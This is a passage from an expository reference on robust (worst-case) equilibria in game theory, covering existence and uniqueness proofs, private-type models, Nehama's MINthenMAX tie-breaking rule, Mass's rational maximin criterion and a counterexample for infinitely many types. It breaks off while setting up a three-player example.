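**Some profile is a best response to itself.** Kakutani's 1941 theorem concerns a nonempty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions and a rule that assigns each point a nonempty, convex subset of that set. If the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own subset. In a robust game, the points are strategy profiles, and the rule assigns to each profile all the profiles in which every player gives a worst-case best response to it. A profile in its own subset is a robust equilibrium. This step uses the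 finite number of players to keep the number of dimensions finite.

No step requires U to be convex. In the traders' game, U consists of just two separate tables.

In an ordinary game, every action used in a mixed best response is itself a best response. Concavity means that a robust player may strictly prefer a mix to every action in it, as the traders do. This rules out a simple adaptation of Nash's 1951 proof, which raises the probability of each action that would do better on its own than the player's current mix.

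The same argument shows that a symmetric robust game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same strategy. The argument now maps each mixed strategy to a single player's worst-case best responses when all the rivals use that strategy. By Kakutani's theorem, some strategy is a best response to itself, and by symmetry it is a best response for everyone. Only the worst-case payoffs have to be symmetric. For example, two firms with different true costs are in the same position in the robust game if each cost could be anything from 0 to 36.

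### One adversary for each player

If U is a bounded polyhedron, a second proof needs only Nash's theorem. Each player gets an adversary, who chooses one of U's corners and may randomize. The player earns its expected payoff under the chosen table, and its adversary earns the negative of that. This turns a robust game with N players into an ordinary finite game with 2N players, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

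In that equilibrium, each adversary uses only the corners that are worst for its player, so player i earns exactly its worst-case payoff, ρᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ). Suppose the player considers switching to another strategy, y. The worst-case payoff of y is at most what y would earn against the adversary's current mix of corners. That, in turn, is at most what xᵢ earns against the same mix, because xᵢ is a best response in the larger game. In symbols, if wᵢ is the adversary's mix and vᵢ is the player's expected payoff against it, then

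ρᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ, wᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, wᵢ) = ρᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

So y has no better guarantee than xᵢ. The same is true for every player, so the players' strategies form a robust equilibrium.

Conversely, every robust equilibrium corresponds to at least one Nash equilibrium of the larger game. With the rivals' strategies held fixed, each player faces its adversary in a zero-sum game, and by the minimax theorem some mix of corners forms a saddle point with the player's strategy. Together, these saddle points form a Nash equilibrium. Several such mixes may exist, so one robust equilibrium can correspond to many Nash equilibria.

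In the traders' game, each adversary picks sun with probability 2 − √3, which leaves its trader indifferent between the two goods. This probability is irrational even though all the payoffs are whole numbers. An ordinary two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, so the traders' robust game is not simply such a game in another form. *Finding Robust Nash equilibria* (Perchet, 2020) shows that if the uncertainty has a suitable linear structure, one can find a robust equilibrium by finding a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game. This direct conversion is not always possible for other kinds of uncertainty.

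### Do the adversaries have to agree?

The proof does not require the adversaries to choose the same table. Suppose an ice cream seller and an umbrella seller each decide whether to open. The ice cream seller gains 3 by opening in the sun and loses 1 by opening in the rain. The umbrella seller gains 3 in the rain and loses 1 in the sun. Neither affects the other's earnings, and staying at home earns nothing.

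In the only robust equilibrium, both sellers stay at home. The ice cream seller guards against rain and the umbrella seller guards against sun, but it can't be both sunny and rainy. No single forecast could justify both decisions either. The ice cream seller should open if the chance of sun is above 1/4, and the umbrella seller should open if it is below 3/4, so at least one of them should open whatever the chance is.

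Each player's guarantee in a robust equilibrium is correct, even though the combination of events that the guarantees protect against may be impossible. The ice cream seller could lose 1 by opening, whatever the umbrella seller fears. The adversaries are a way of calculating each player's guarantee separately, not a shared prediction about the world.

Making the adversaries agree would also create a problem, because a single adversary would need a goal. It could not minimize both sellers' earnings at once, since the weather that hurts one helps the other. If it minimized their total earnings, for example, neither seller would still be maximizing its own worst-case earnings.

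The objection is stronger for the players as a group. If both sellers opened and shared their earnings equally, each would get 1 in either weather. They miss this opportunity because each considers only its own earnings. A robust equilibrium therefore does not show how well the players could protect themselves together.

The adversaries' choices are always compatible when the players' payoffs vary independently. In the duopoly in which neither firm knows any costs, both firms plan for a cost of 36. Both costs could be 36, so a single possible state of the world justifies both firms' caution.

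### Prices, quantities and other continuous choices

Many games have infinitely many actions. A firm can choose any quantity in a range, for example, and a radio transmitter can divide its power between channels in any proportion. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, extended the existence theorem from payoff tables to a broader class of payoff functions. A robust equilibrium exists, without any need to randomize, under the following conditions:

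- There are finitely many players, and each chooses from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions.
- Each player's utility is jointly continuous in all the players' choices and the uncertain parameters.
- The set U of possible parameters is nonempty and compact.
- For every parameter in U and every choice by the rivals, a player's utility is quasi-concave in its own choice.

A function is quasi-concave if its value at any point between two others is never below the lower of the values at those two points. Along a line, such a function never falls and then rises again, although it may have flat stretches. Every concave function is quasi-concave, but some quasi-concave functions, such as a bell curve, are not concave.

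The proof has the same structure as before. Continuity now follows from Claude Berge's maximum theorem, which implies that the minimum of a jointly continuous function over a fixed compact set varies continuously with the other variables. The minimum is also quasi-concave. To show this, Crespi and colleagues, in their later paper, take a point z between x and y and the parameter that is worst at z. Under that parameter, the payoff at z is at least the lower of the payoffs at x and y, and each of those is at least the worst-case payoff at the same point. They then apply a 1954 theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu to the ordinary game with these worst-case payoffs.

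Crespi and colleagues assume that U is convex for a different reason. Convexity keeps the smaller sets that represent lower levels of uncertainty inside U. If their conditions hold at one level of uncertainty, an equilibrium therefore exists at every lower level, including in the nominal game.

In *The uniqueness of the robust Nash equilibrium in N-person noncooperative games*, Nishimura, Hayashi and Fukushima do not assume that U is convex. Their players minimize costs, and each player's cost is convex in its own strategy, which is equivalent to a concave payoff. The players may also misjudge what their rivals are doing, in which case each considers a compact set of possible rival strategies that varies continuously with the true ones. An equilibrium still exists because the worst-case cost remains continuous, and convex in the player's own strategy.

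*Robust Additively Coupled Games* (Parsaeefard, Sharafat and van der Schaar, 2011) proves that a robust equilibrium exists among users of a communication network who interfere with one another. Each user observes the total interference on each channel with an error that lies within a ball. The set of possible observations moves when the other users change their power, so the paper treats the problem as a generalized game, in which one player's choices affect what is possible for another. One can also treat the error itself as the unknown. The error lies in the same ball whatever the users do, so the general theorem applies directly.

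If utilities are not quasi-concave, players may have to randomize, and the conditions on their choices, on continuity and on U are then enough for a robust equilibrium to exist. Because a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over infinitely many choices, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg proved separately in 1952. The worst-case expected payoff is concave for the same reason as in the finite game.

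### Why a minimum is easier to handle than an average

Taking a minimum preserves quasi-concavity, but taking an average may not. Suppose a kiosk chooses a spot x kilometres from the west end of a one-kilometre beach. All the customers will be at one end, and none will walk more than 250 metres. The kiosk earns max(0, 1 − 4x) if the customers are in the west and max(0, 4x − 3) if they are in the east.

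Both of these functions are quasi-concave, since the first falls to zero and stays there, and the second stays at zero and then rises. Their average is 1/2 at both ends and zero in the middle, so it is not quasi-concave. Their minimum is zero everywhere, because the kiosk is always too far from at least one end, and a constant function is quasi-concave.

This difference can determine whether an equilibrium without randomization exists. Suppose there is also a busker who stands y kilometres from the west end and wants to be as close as possible to the kiosk, with payoff −(y − x)². The customers dislike the music, so they spend in proportion to the busker's distance from their end. The kiosk then earns y · max(0, 1 − 4x) from customers in the west or (1 − y) · max(0, 4x − 3) from customers in the east.

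If the kiosk's owner thinks the two ends are equally likely and maximizes average earnings, the owner moves the kiosk to the end farther from the busker. The busker follows, and the owner moves the kiosk to the other end. They can't settle in the middle either, because the kiosk earns nothing there and would earn more at either end. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

If the owner instead maximizes the worst-case payoff, every spot is equally good because the worst-case payoff is zero at each one. Any profile in which the busker stands beside the kiosk is therefore a robust equilibrium. These equilibria exist only because the owner is indifferent, so they don't help determine where to put the kiosk.

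It also depends on the owner being unable to randomize. With the busker in the middle, an owner who tosses a coin between the two ends expects 1/4 wherever the customers are, which is better than zero. In an ordinary game, however, a player who cannot gain by switching to another pure strategy cannot gain by randomizing either. The same is true in a robust game whose utilities are concave in the player's own choice, because the player can replace any random choice with its average and do at least as well under every possible utility function. Quasi-concavity alone does not guarantee this.

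The conditions for existence are sufficient but not necessary. Sometimes uncertainty creates an equilibrium that the nominal game lacks. Suppose the first player chooses x and the second chooses y, both between −1 and 1. The second player wants to match the first and receives −(y − x)². The first receives ax²/2 − xy, where a has a nominal value of 0.5 but can range from −0.5 to 1.5.

In the nominal game, the first player's payoff curves upwards in x, so the best choice is −1 or 1, whichever is farther from y. The second player then follows, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the worst case, a is −0.5 and the payoff curves downwards. The first player's best response is then −2y, as long as that is between −1 and 1, and the only robust equilibrium is for both players to choose 0. Nishimura and colleagues prove more generally that, for quadratic costs whose coefficients lie in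 balls, a robust equilibrium exists even if some of the possible cost functions are not convex, as long as the uncertainty is large enough to make the worst-case cost convex.

### When is there only one equilibrium?

A game with several robust equilibria leaves the players to work out which one the others have in mind. The standard condition for a unique equilibrium comes from work on ordinary games by J. B. Rosen in 1965. It concerns each player's marginal payoff, the slope of its payoff as its own choice increases. Let x and x′ be any two different profiles, and let gᵢ be player i's marginal payoff. The condition, strict monotonicity, is that

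Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x)) < 0.

If the players' payoffs are concave in their own choices, this condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose x and x′ were both equilibria. No player would gain by moving from x towards x′, so the sum of (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)gᵢ(x) would be at most zero. No player would gain by moving from x′ towards x either, so the sum of (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)gᵢ(x′) would be at least zero. The second sum minus the first would then be at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

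Roughly, the condition requires a player's own choice to affect its marginal payoff more than the rivals' choices do. In the duopoly with unknown costs, firm 1's marginal profit is 120 − 2x₁ − x₂ − c₁, which falls by 2 for each extra unit firm 1 produces and by 1 for each extra unit firm 2 produces. If the two firms' outputs change by d₁ and d₂, the sum in the condition is −(d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)²), which is negative unless both changes are zero. The worst-case cost is 36 for any output, so the condition also holds in the robust game, and its equilibrium of 28 units each is the only one.

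In other games, the worst-case payoff has a kink wherever the worst parameter changes, as at the top of the first trader's tent-shaped graph, and the marginal payoff does not exist at a kink. Crespi and colleagues avoid kinks by finding conditions under which each profile has only one worst parameter. It helps, for instance, if utilities are linear in the parameters and U is strictly convex, like a disc but unlike a square. They also give conditions, including strict monotonicity of the nominal game, under which the robust equilibrium is unique when uncertainty is low enough.

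Nishimura and colleagues allow kinks. At each kink, they require strict monotonicity for every choice of slope between those on either side. The proof by subtraction then works as before. They call the resulting conditions rather restrictive and see much room for improvement.

Uncertainty can make an equilibrium unique. Suppose every nominal cost in a game is zero, so that every profile is a Nash equilibrium. If the true costs lie in balls around zero, a player's worst-case cost grows with the length of its strategy, as it did for the trader whose errors lay in a disc. The shortest strategy is an even mix of all the actions, so the only robust equilibrium is for every player to choose that mix.

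The general theorem of Nishimura and colleagues for quadratic costs uses two matrices, one containing the nominal cost coefficients and the other the radii of the balls. The robust equilibrium is unique if one of these matrices is positive definite and the other is at least positive semidefinite. A matrix A is positive definite if zᵀAz is positive for every nonzero vector z, and positive semidefinite if zᵀAz is never negative.

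They also followed the equilibria of a three-player game as they enlarged some of the balls. The nominal game has three Nash equilibria, and the robust game also had three at first. Two of these moved closer together and nearly coincided when the parameter that controls the radii reached 1.1485. At 1.5, the researchers found only one equilibrium, even though they ran their solver from 100 random starting points. Such a search could miss an equilibrium, but the other two probably disappeared, because they had already nearly merged.

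Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Crespi and colleagues study a game in which two identical players choose x and y between 0 and 1.8, and the first gets

x(1 + α(1 − x) − y).

The second player's payoff has the same form. α has a nominal value of 0.6, and at the highest level of uncertainty it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. The nominal game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose about 0.73. The robust game has seven. In one of them both players choose about 0.92, and in the other six they choose different numbers, such as 1 and 0.5.

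A higher α reduces the payoff of a player who chooses more than 1, so the worst α for that player is 0.8. It raises the payoff of a player who chooses less than 1, for whom the worst α is 0.1. When α is 0.1, an increase of one in a player's own choice lowers its marginal payoff by only 2α, or 0.2, while an increase of one in the rival's choice lowers it by 1. The players therefore react very strongly to each other, and strict monotonicity fails.

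Monotonicity holds in this game as long as every possible α exceeds 0.5. If the uncertainty set grows steadily from the nominal value to its full size, this condition holds for the first fifth of the growth, and the robust equilibrium is unique over that range. The asymmetric equilibria appear beyond that point. The symmetric equilibrium exists at every level of uncertainty and moves smoothly from 0.73 to 0.92. Crespi and colleagues prove that such a smooth path back to the nominal equilibrium exists whenever each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own choice and the robust equilibrium is unique at each level.

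For communication networks, Parsaeefard and colleagues give a test based on a matrix with one row and one column for each user. Each diagonal entry is the smallest curvature of a user's utility in its own strategy, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the largest effect of another user on that user's marginal utility. The nominal equilibrium is unique if this is a P-matrix, meaning that its determinant and those of all smaller matrices formed by deleting matching rows and columns are positive. In their two-user example, the diagonal entries are 1.54 and 1.22 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.016 and −0.0012, so the matrix easily passes the test.

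They conclude that the robust equilibrium is then also unique for any bounded uncertainty, however large. They argue that uncertainty changes the users' marginal utilities by only a bounded amount. But a bounded change can destroy uniqueness. For example, adding the bounded term 2 sin x to −x increases the number of zeros from one to three.

They make the same claim about uncertain channel gains, which measure how strongly one user's signal interferes with another's. A simple case contradicts it. Two users each divide one unit of power between two channels to maximize their own total data rate, and both channels have a noise level of 1. If the rival puts b units on the first channel and the gain is g, a user's best response is to put 1/2 + g(1/2 − b) units on that channel, or the nearest amount between 0 and 1. When the gain is 0.01, the matrix passes the test, and the only equilibrium is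 for both users to divide their power evenly.

If the gain could be wrong by up to 1.5, the worst case for each user is a gain of 1.51, whatever they do, so the robust game is the same as an ordinary game with a known gain of 1.51. It has two further equilibria, in which each user puts all its power on a different channel. Parsaeefard and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of power control in which uniqueness did depend on the size of the uncertainty, and this example supports that result.

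## What if each player knows its own utility but not its rivals'?

Players who know their own utility functions can act on that knowledge, and their rivals can expect them to. A strategy is therefore a plan that assigns an action, or a mix of actions, to each of a player's types, like the duopoly plan of making 40 − c/2 units at cost c. In a robust equilibrium, every type of every player now plays a worst-case best response to the other players' plans.

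Consider one type t of a player. It knows its own utility function, uₜ, and a set R of type combinations that its rivals might have. It also knows the rivals' plans, s, and therefore what each combination r in R would do. It chooses the strategy x that solves

max over x of [ min over r in R of uₜ(x, s(r)) ].

When each player knows its own utility but not its rivals', the adversary chooses the rivals' utility functions, and the rivals' plans determine what they do with those utilities. When players don't know their own payoffs, the adversary instead changes how much an action is worth to them.

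The set R can depend on the player's own type. If two firms buy the same raw material, they might know that their costs differ by at most 6. A firm with a cost of 30 could then rule out any rival with a cost below 24.

Players learn their types before they consider the worst case, and Nehama treats each type's choice as a separate problem. If a firm instead chose its whole plan before learning its own cost, it would have little reason to plan well for low costs. In the duopoly, its lowest profit would come when its own cost was 36 and its rival made 40 units. It could then earn at most 484, by making 22 units. At zero cost, it would earn at least 484 from any output between 7 and 73 units, so it could plan any of these outputs without lowering its guaranteed profit. Once the firm knows that its cost is zero, its only worst-case best response is to make 40 units.

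### Why finitely many types are enough

A robust equilibrium in mixed strategies exists if there are finitely many players, actions and types, and payoffs are bounded. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved this in 2006 (Theorem 6), and Nehama proved a version (Theorem 4) that also covers players who are partly unsure of their own payoffs. In Nehama's model, utility can depend on an unknown state of the world, and a player's type is what the player has learned about that state.

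The earlier fixed-point proof also works here if we treat each type as a separate player. For example, if one firm has three possible costs and the other has two, there are five players, each choosing a mixed strategy. Types of the same firm never play against each other, so they don't affect each other's payoffs.

With the rivals' plans fixed, each combination of rival types gives a list of expected payoffs, one for each of the player's actions. There are finitely many lists, and a small change in a rival's plan changes each of them only slightly. The worst-case payoff is therefore still continuous, and concave in the type's own strategy, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. With infinitely many types, a robust equilibrium may not exist.

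### The threshold game

The threshold game, an example constructed for this reference, has an equilibrium simple enough to check by hand. Player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 2's type is a number c that only player 2 knows. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1; c | 0; 1 |
| B | 0; c | 3; 0 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 plays A. Player 2 gets c from L and expects x from R, so it prefers L if c is above x and R if c is below x. Only a type with c equal to x is willing to randomize.

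Suppose player 1 knows that c is either 1/6 or 1/2 but has no probabilities for the two values. In the equilibrium, player 1 plays A with probability 1/2. Type 1/6 plays R, and type 1/2 plays L with probability 3/4.

R is worth 1/2 to both types of player 2. Type 1/6 would get only 1/6 from L, so it plays R. Type 1/2 would also get 1/2 from L, so any mix is a best response, including the one with probability 3/4.

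Against a type that plays L with probability m, player 1 expects mx + 3(1 − m)(1 − x). For type 1/6, m is 0 and this equals 3(1 − x). For type 1/2, m is 3/4 and it equals 3x/4 + 3(1 − x)/4, which is 3/4 for every x. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee more than 3/4. At x = 1/2 it expects 3/2 against type 1/6 and 3/4 against type 1/2, so it already guarantees the maximum of 3/4 and has no reason to change.

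There is no other equilibrium, as one can see by trying the other values of x:

- If x is below 1/6, both types play L, and player 1 would rather play A for certain.
- If x is exactly 1/6, type 1/2 plays L. Whatever type 1/6 does, player 1 would rather raise x to at least 3/4.
- If x is between 1/6 and 1/2, type 1/6 plays R and type 1/2 plays L. Player 1's worst-case payoff is the smaller of x and 3(1 − x), which is highest at x = 3/4.
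- If x is above 1/2, both types play R, and player 1 would rather play B for certain.

At x = 1/2, type 1/2 must also play L with probability 3/4. If it played L more often, player 1 would move to x = 3/4, and if less often, to x = 0.

Player 1's ignorance does not lower its guarantee in this game. If it knew that c was 1/6, the only equilibrium would have x = 1/6, with payoffs of 3/4 for player 1 and 1/6 for player 2. Because player 1 must also allow for type 1/2, it plays A more often, and type 1/6 responds by always playing R. Against type 1/6, player 1's expected payoff therefore rises to 3/2, and player 2's rises to 1/2.

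### Too many equilibria

Against these plans, every x from 0 to 3/4 gives player 1 the same guarantee, but only x = 1/2 keeps type 1/2 willing to randomize. In other games, such indifference rules out almost nothing. Nehama shows this with an example in which two people want to meet at one of four places along a street, LL, L, R and RR, with distances of 10, 9 and 8 between neighbouring places.

Each person starts at one of the four places and doesn't know where the other starts. Both would rather meet than not, and both prefer a meeting place closer to their own starting point. If they miss each other, they don't care where they went.

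If the first person goes to L from every starting point, the second should go to L too. But if the first person goes to LL from some starting points and RR from others, then in the worst case the two miss each other wherever the second person goes. All four places are therefore worst-case best responses, including L, where the first person never goes.

Each person has 4⁴, or 256, plans, which makes 65,536 pairs of plans. A pair is an equilibrium whenever each person's plan leads to at least two different places, depending on the starting point. This is true of 63,504 pairs. In four more equilibria, both people always go to one agreed place. Together, these make up 97 percent of all pairs. In one equilibrium, each person always goes to whichever of LL and RR is farther away. Nehama also shows that with n players, m places and at least t types for each player, the share of equilibria is more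 than (1 − 1/mᵗ⁻¹)ⁿ.

This count covers only people who do not randomize. Someone who mixes LL and RR has a positive chance of meeting the other person at either, which is better than a worst case of no meeting.

Randomizing removes many odd equilibria, but not all. Suppose Alice and Bob still get 2 for meeting at their own favourite concert and 1 for meeting at the other, but neither knows which composer the other prefers. Everybody going to their favourite is not an equilibrium, because Alice could then guarantee 2/3 by mixing, as before.

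In one equilibrium, everybody goes to their favourite concert with probability 2/3. In another, that probability is only 1/3, so people mostly go to the concert they like less. In each equilibrium, one of the two possible Bobs gives Alice an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever she does. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees her that much, and no strategy can guarantee more.

### Breaking ties by the best outcome

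Nehama's remedy is a tie-breaking rule called MINthenMAX. A player still chooses the action with the highest worst outcome. If several actions tie, the player picks the one among them with the highest best outcome.

On the street, someone who might miss the other person wherever they go now picks the best place where a meeting is possible. If the first person goes to either LL or RR, the second no longer considers L or R and chooses whichever of LL and RR is closer. In general, each equilibrium corresponds to a set of meeting places, and everybody goes to the closest place in the set. The four places form 15 possible sets, so the number of equilibria falls from 63,508 to 15. Four of these have a single meeting place, and 11 have two or more.

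Nehama argues against breaking ties by the second-worst outcome, then the third-worst and so on, though that might seem more natural. Suppose Alice is choosing a concert, and one possible Bob will go to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. Bach could give her 2 or 0, and Stravinsky could give her 0 or 1. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so under this rule she should choose Bach, which has the better second-worst outcome. Now suppose she remembers that a Bob who goes to Stravinsky might support either of two soccer teams. In the three resulting cases, Bach gives her 2, 0 and 0, and Stravinsky 0, 1 and 1. The second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 1, so she should switch to Stravinsky, even though Bob's soccer team has no bearing on the concert.

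To rule this out, Nehama requires that a decision stay the same when a player splits one case into two with identical outcomes. In addition, an action must not rank below another if it does at least as well in every case, and the names of the cases must not matter. Nehama proves that any rule that meets these requirements depends only on each action's worst and best outcomes. Among such rules that respect the worst-case ranking, MINthenMAX breaks the most ties. An equilibrium under MINthenMAX is therefore also an equilibrium under every other rule in this family, so a mediator could propose it without knowing how the players break ties.

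The requirement about splitting cases is the most demanding of the three. A player who accepts it must treat an action that succeeds against one possible rival in a hundred the same as one that succeeds against ninety-nine, as long as the two actions have the same best and worst outcomes. That is reasonable if the list of rivals only describes what the player doesn't know. It is harder to accept if the player thinks the number of cases is evidence about the odds, but such a player is no longer completely ignorant of the odds.

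Under MINthenMAX, an equilibrium is also no longer guaranteed to exist. In the threshold game, every x from 0 to 3/4 guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3/4, but x = 0 also gives it a chance of getting 3 against type 1/6. Player 1 would therefore switch to B, and the game's only equilibrium would disappear. Nehama uses a similar game, with two actions for each player and two types for one of them, to prove that a MINthenMAX equilibrium may not exist even if players can randomize.

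Equilibria in which no player randomizes always exist in Nehama's meeting games and in a simple model of trade. In one example of the trade model, an item is worth between 10 and 30 to a seller and between 20 and 40 to a buyer. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two prices.

If both values were known, the buyer and seller would name the same price in any equilibrium with trade. When each knows only its own value, Nehama finds an equilibrium with two prices, 15 and 35. The seller asks for 15 if it values the item at 15 or less, and for 35 otherwise. The buyer offers 35 if it values the item at 35 or more, and 15 otherwise.

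A buyer who values the item at 38 offers 35 and gains at least 3 whichever seller they face. A buyer who values it at 30 could lose money by offering 35, and can't guarantee a gain with a lower offer because the seller may be asking for 35. Many offers therefore have the same worst-case gain of zero. Under the tie-breaking rule, the buyer offers 15, which gives the largest gain if the seller is asking for 15.

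With a single price of 25, buyers who value the item at less than 25 and sellers who value it at more don't take part. With two prices, everybody takes part, though not everybody trades. A seller who values the item at 16 asks for 35, and a buyer who values it at 34 offers 15, so they miss a trade worth 18 to them together.

### What if the rivals' plans are unknown too?

All these equilibria assume that each player knows its rivals' plans. Players who meet only once, or whose game has several equilibria, may have no way of knowing them. Mass (2020), in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for this situation called the rational maximin criterion. It has two steps:

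1. Repeatedly delete the actions that are not a best response to any belief about what remains, as in the duopoly with unknown plans. The surviving actions are called rationalizable, a concept that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced separately in 1984.
2. Choose the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against the rivals' surviving strategies.

In Mass's main model, players know the odds of each rival type but not what each type will do. Nehama assumes players know what each type will do but not the odds. The duopoly firm that guards against 52 units from its rival knows neither.

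Mass illustrates the two steps with a game in which both players know all the payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10; 10 | 0; 9 | 0; 0 |
| B | 5; 1 | 5; 9 | 0; 0 |
| C | 4; 1 | 4; 9 | 4; 0 |
| D | 1; 10 | 6; 9 | 0; 0 |

A row player who guards against every column chooses C, which guarantees 4. But the column player has no reason to choose Z, which always gives it 0, when Y always gives it 9. Without Z, the row player has no reason to choose C, because B gives 5 in both remaining columns. No other strategy can be eliminated, so the row player compares the worst cases of A, B and D, which are 0, 5 and 1, and chooses B. Assuming that the column player is rational therefore raises the row player's guarantee from 4 to 5.

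If the column player follows the same rule, it chooses Y, which guarantees it 9, over X, which could give it as little as 1. The row player then gets 5 and the column player gets 9, although both would get 10 in the game's only pure equilibrium, A and X. Each player applies the rule separately, so their choices need not form an equilibrium. B and Y do not, because the row player would get 6 by switching to D.

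### Bidding against the highest rational bid

Mass applies the criterion to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In an example with two bidders, each values the item at 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the bids tie, the bidder with the higher value wins, and if their values are also equal, each has an equal chance of winning.

A bidder with a value of 1 can bid 0 and still beat a rival with a value of 0, which gives it an expected payoff of at least 0.5. It would never bid more than 0.5, because its payoff would then be less than 0.5 even if it were certain to win. Every bid up to 0.5 is rationalizable.

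The worst case for a bidder with a value of 1 is a rival with the same value who bids 0.5. Outbidding this rival would earn slightly less than 0.5 on average. Bidding 0 gives up on beating this rival but still earns 0.5 on average, so the bidder bids 0.

If both bidders follow the criterion, both always bid 0, the seller earns nothing, and the worst case each bidder guards against never occurs. In the usual Bayesian equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 1 randomizes its bid between 0 and 0.5, and the seller earns 0.25 on average.

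With more possible values, some bids are positive. Suppose the values 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally likely. A bidder with a value of 0.5 can earn 1/6 by bidding 0, so it never bids more than 1/3. A bidder with a value of 1 can earn 4/9 by bidding 1/3, which is sure to beat both lower types, so it never bids more than 5/9. Under the criterion, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0, and one with a value of 1 bids 1/3.

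An earlier version of Mass's *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty* extends the result to any number of bidders and values. Each bidder assumes that every rival will make the highest rational bid for its value. It doesn't try to beat rivals with an equal or higher value, and bids just enough to be sure of beating those with some lower value. The higher a bidder's value, the higher the rival value it aims to beat, so the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value.

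That result requires bidders to know how likely each value is. The same version also considers bidders who know only which values are possible and what the average value is. A bidder with a below-average value then expects to earn nothing in the worst case, and every bid from zero up to its own value is equally good. As on Nehama's street, greater uncertainty leaves players indifferent between very different actions. Bidders with above-average values randomize, and the item no longer always goes to the bidder who values it most.

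The criterion changes behaviour much less when the highest rational action is close to the equilibrium action. Mass also studies contests in which a player's chance of winning a prize is its share of the total effort. If both players have the same known cost of effort, the highest rational effort equals the equilibrium effort, so the criterion selects the equilibrium. If each player's cost is equally likely to be high or low, a low-cost player works harder than in equilibrium and a high-cost player works less. When one cost is twice the other and the prize is worth 1, these differences are below 1 percent.

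In trade, by contrast, the criterion can leave players with no guidance. Mass considers a buyer with two possible values and a seller with two possible costs. A seller who expects the buyer to offer the buyer's highest possible value can rationally ask for that much. The buyer's worst case is therefore zero gain for every offer from the seller's lowest possible cost up to the buyer's own value. The seller is in the same position. In Nehama's model, a buyer who values the item at 38 can count on gaining 3 only because the buyer knows that the seller never asks for more than 35.

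Mass finds that commitment can restore some of what the players lose. If the buyer commits to a high enough minimum offer, a low-cost seller would rather ask a price that both types of buyer will accept than hold out for the highest price. This limits what a low-cost seller will ask, so a high-value buyer can count on a positive expected gain.

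## When does a robust equilibrium fail to exist?

The existence proofs for robust games require a compact set of strategies, a worst-case payoff that changes continuously with the rivals' strategies, and best responses that form convex sets. Each of these conditions can fail even when payoffs are bounded and players can randomize.

### Infinitely many types

A game with private information can lack a robust equilibrium even when its uncertainty set is bounded. This contradicts Theorem 8 of Aghassi and Bertsimas's 2006 paper, which states that an equilibrium exists for any bounded uncertainty set, even one with infinitely many types. The counterexample and repairs below were worked out for this reference and are not published results.

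In the threshold game, player 1 plays A with probability x, and player 2 gets a payoff of c, its type, from playing L and x from playing R. Suppose c can be any number from 1/6 up to but not including 1/2.

As with two types, player 1 wants to raise x whenever x is below 1/2, and wants to play B for certain whenever x is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every type now strictly prefers R, so player 1 would also switch to B. There is no equilibrium, because no value of x is a best response to the other player's replies to it. Adding type 1/2 restores the equilibrium at x = 1/2, because that type is indifferent there and can play L with probability 3/4.

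The proof of Theorem 8 assumes that the set of plans is compact under the supremum norm, which measures the distance between two plans by their largest difference at any type. This is true for finitely many types but not for infinitely many. Suppose a plan has types below some cutoff play R and the rest play L. Two such plans with different cutoffs assign opposite actions to the types in between, so they are as far apart as two plans can be, however close their cutoffs are. Any infinite sequence in a compact set must contain plans that are arbitrarily close to one another, but a sequence of plans with different cutoffs does not, so the set of plans is not compact.

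One could instead say that plans converge if each type's action converges. The set of plans is then compact, but the worst-case payoff is no longer continuous. As the cutoff rises towards 1/2, each type eventually switches to R, so the plans converge to everybody playing R. At any cutoff below 1/2, some types still play L, so playing B for certain guarantees player 1 nothing, whereas in the limit it guarantees 3.

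The theorem does hold for approximate equilibria, in which each type's worst-case payoff is within some small ε of the best it could get. In the threshold game, a type within ε of 1/2 loses less than ε by playing L with probability 3/4 when x is 1/2, so it can replace the missing type.

The same idea works in any game with finitely many players and actions and bounded payoffs, as long as each type considers every combination of rival types possible. We sort each player's types into finitely many groups, so that payoffs within a group differ by at most ε/2, and choose one representative from each group. The game among the representatives has a robust equilibrium because there are finitely many of them. Every other type then copies its representative. Players face the same set of rival strategies as in the game among the representatives, and a type loses at most ε by copying.

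### Does it help if the set of types is closed?

The set of types in the counterexample lacks its upper endpoint, and adding that endpoint restores the equilibrium. With two players, finitely many actions, and uncertainty only about player 2's utility function, a robust equilibrium always exists if the set of types is closed and bounded.

The proof uses larger and larger finite selections of types that gradually fill the set. Each selection gives a game with an equilibrium. Along some sequence of these games, player 1's strategies converge to a strategy x, and the sets of replies converge to a set S. Each reply in S is a best response to x for some type, because the set of types is closed. Player 1's worst-case payoff against S is highest at x, where it equals v. By the minimax theorem, some weighted average of replies in S limits player 1's payoff to at most v.

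S may contain several replies by the same type, but a plan can assign each type only one. In that case, the type can play the average of its replies, using the weights from the minimax theorem, because an average of best responses is also a best response. Player 1 still can't guarantee more than v, and x still guarantees v, so this is an equilibrium.

With a third player, this repair can fail because two players may need the same type to play different averages. Suppose player 2 chooses L, M or R, while players 1 and 3 choose A with probabilities x and y, and B otherwise. Their expected payoffs are as follows.

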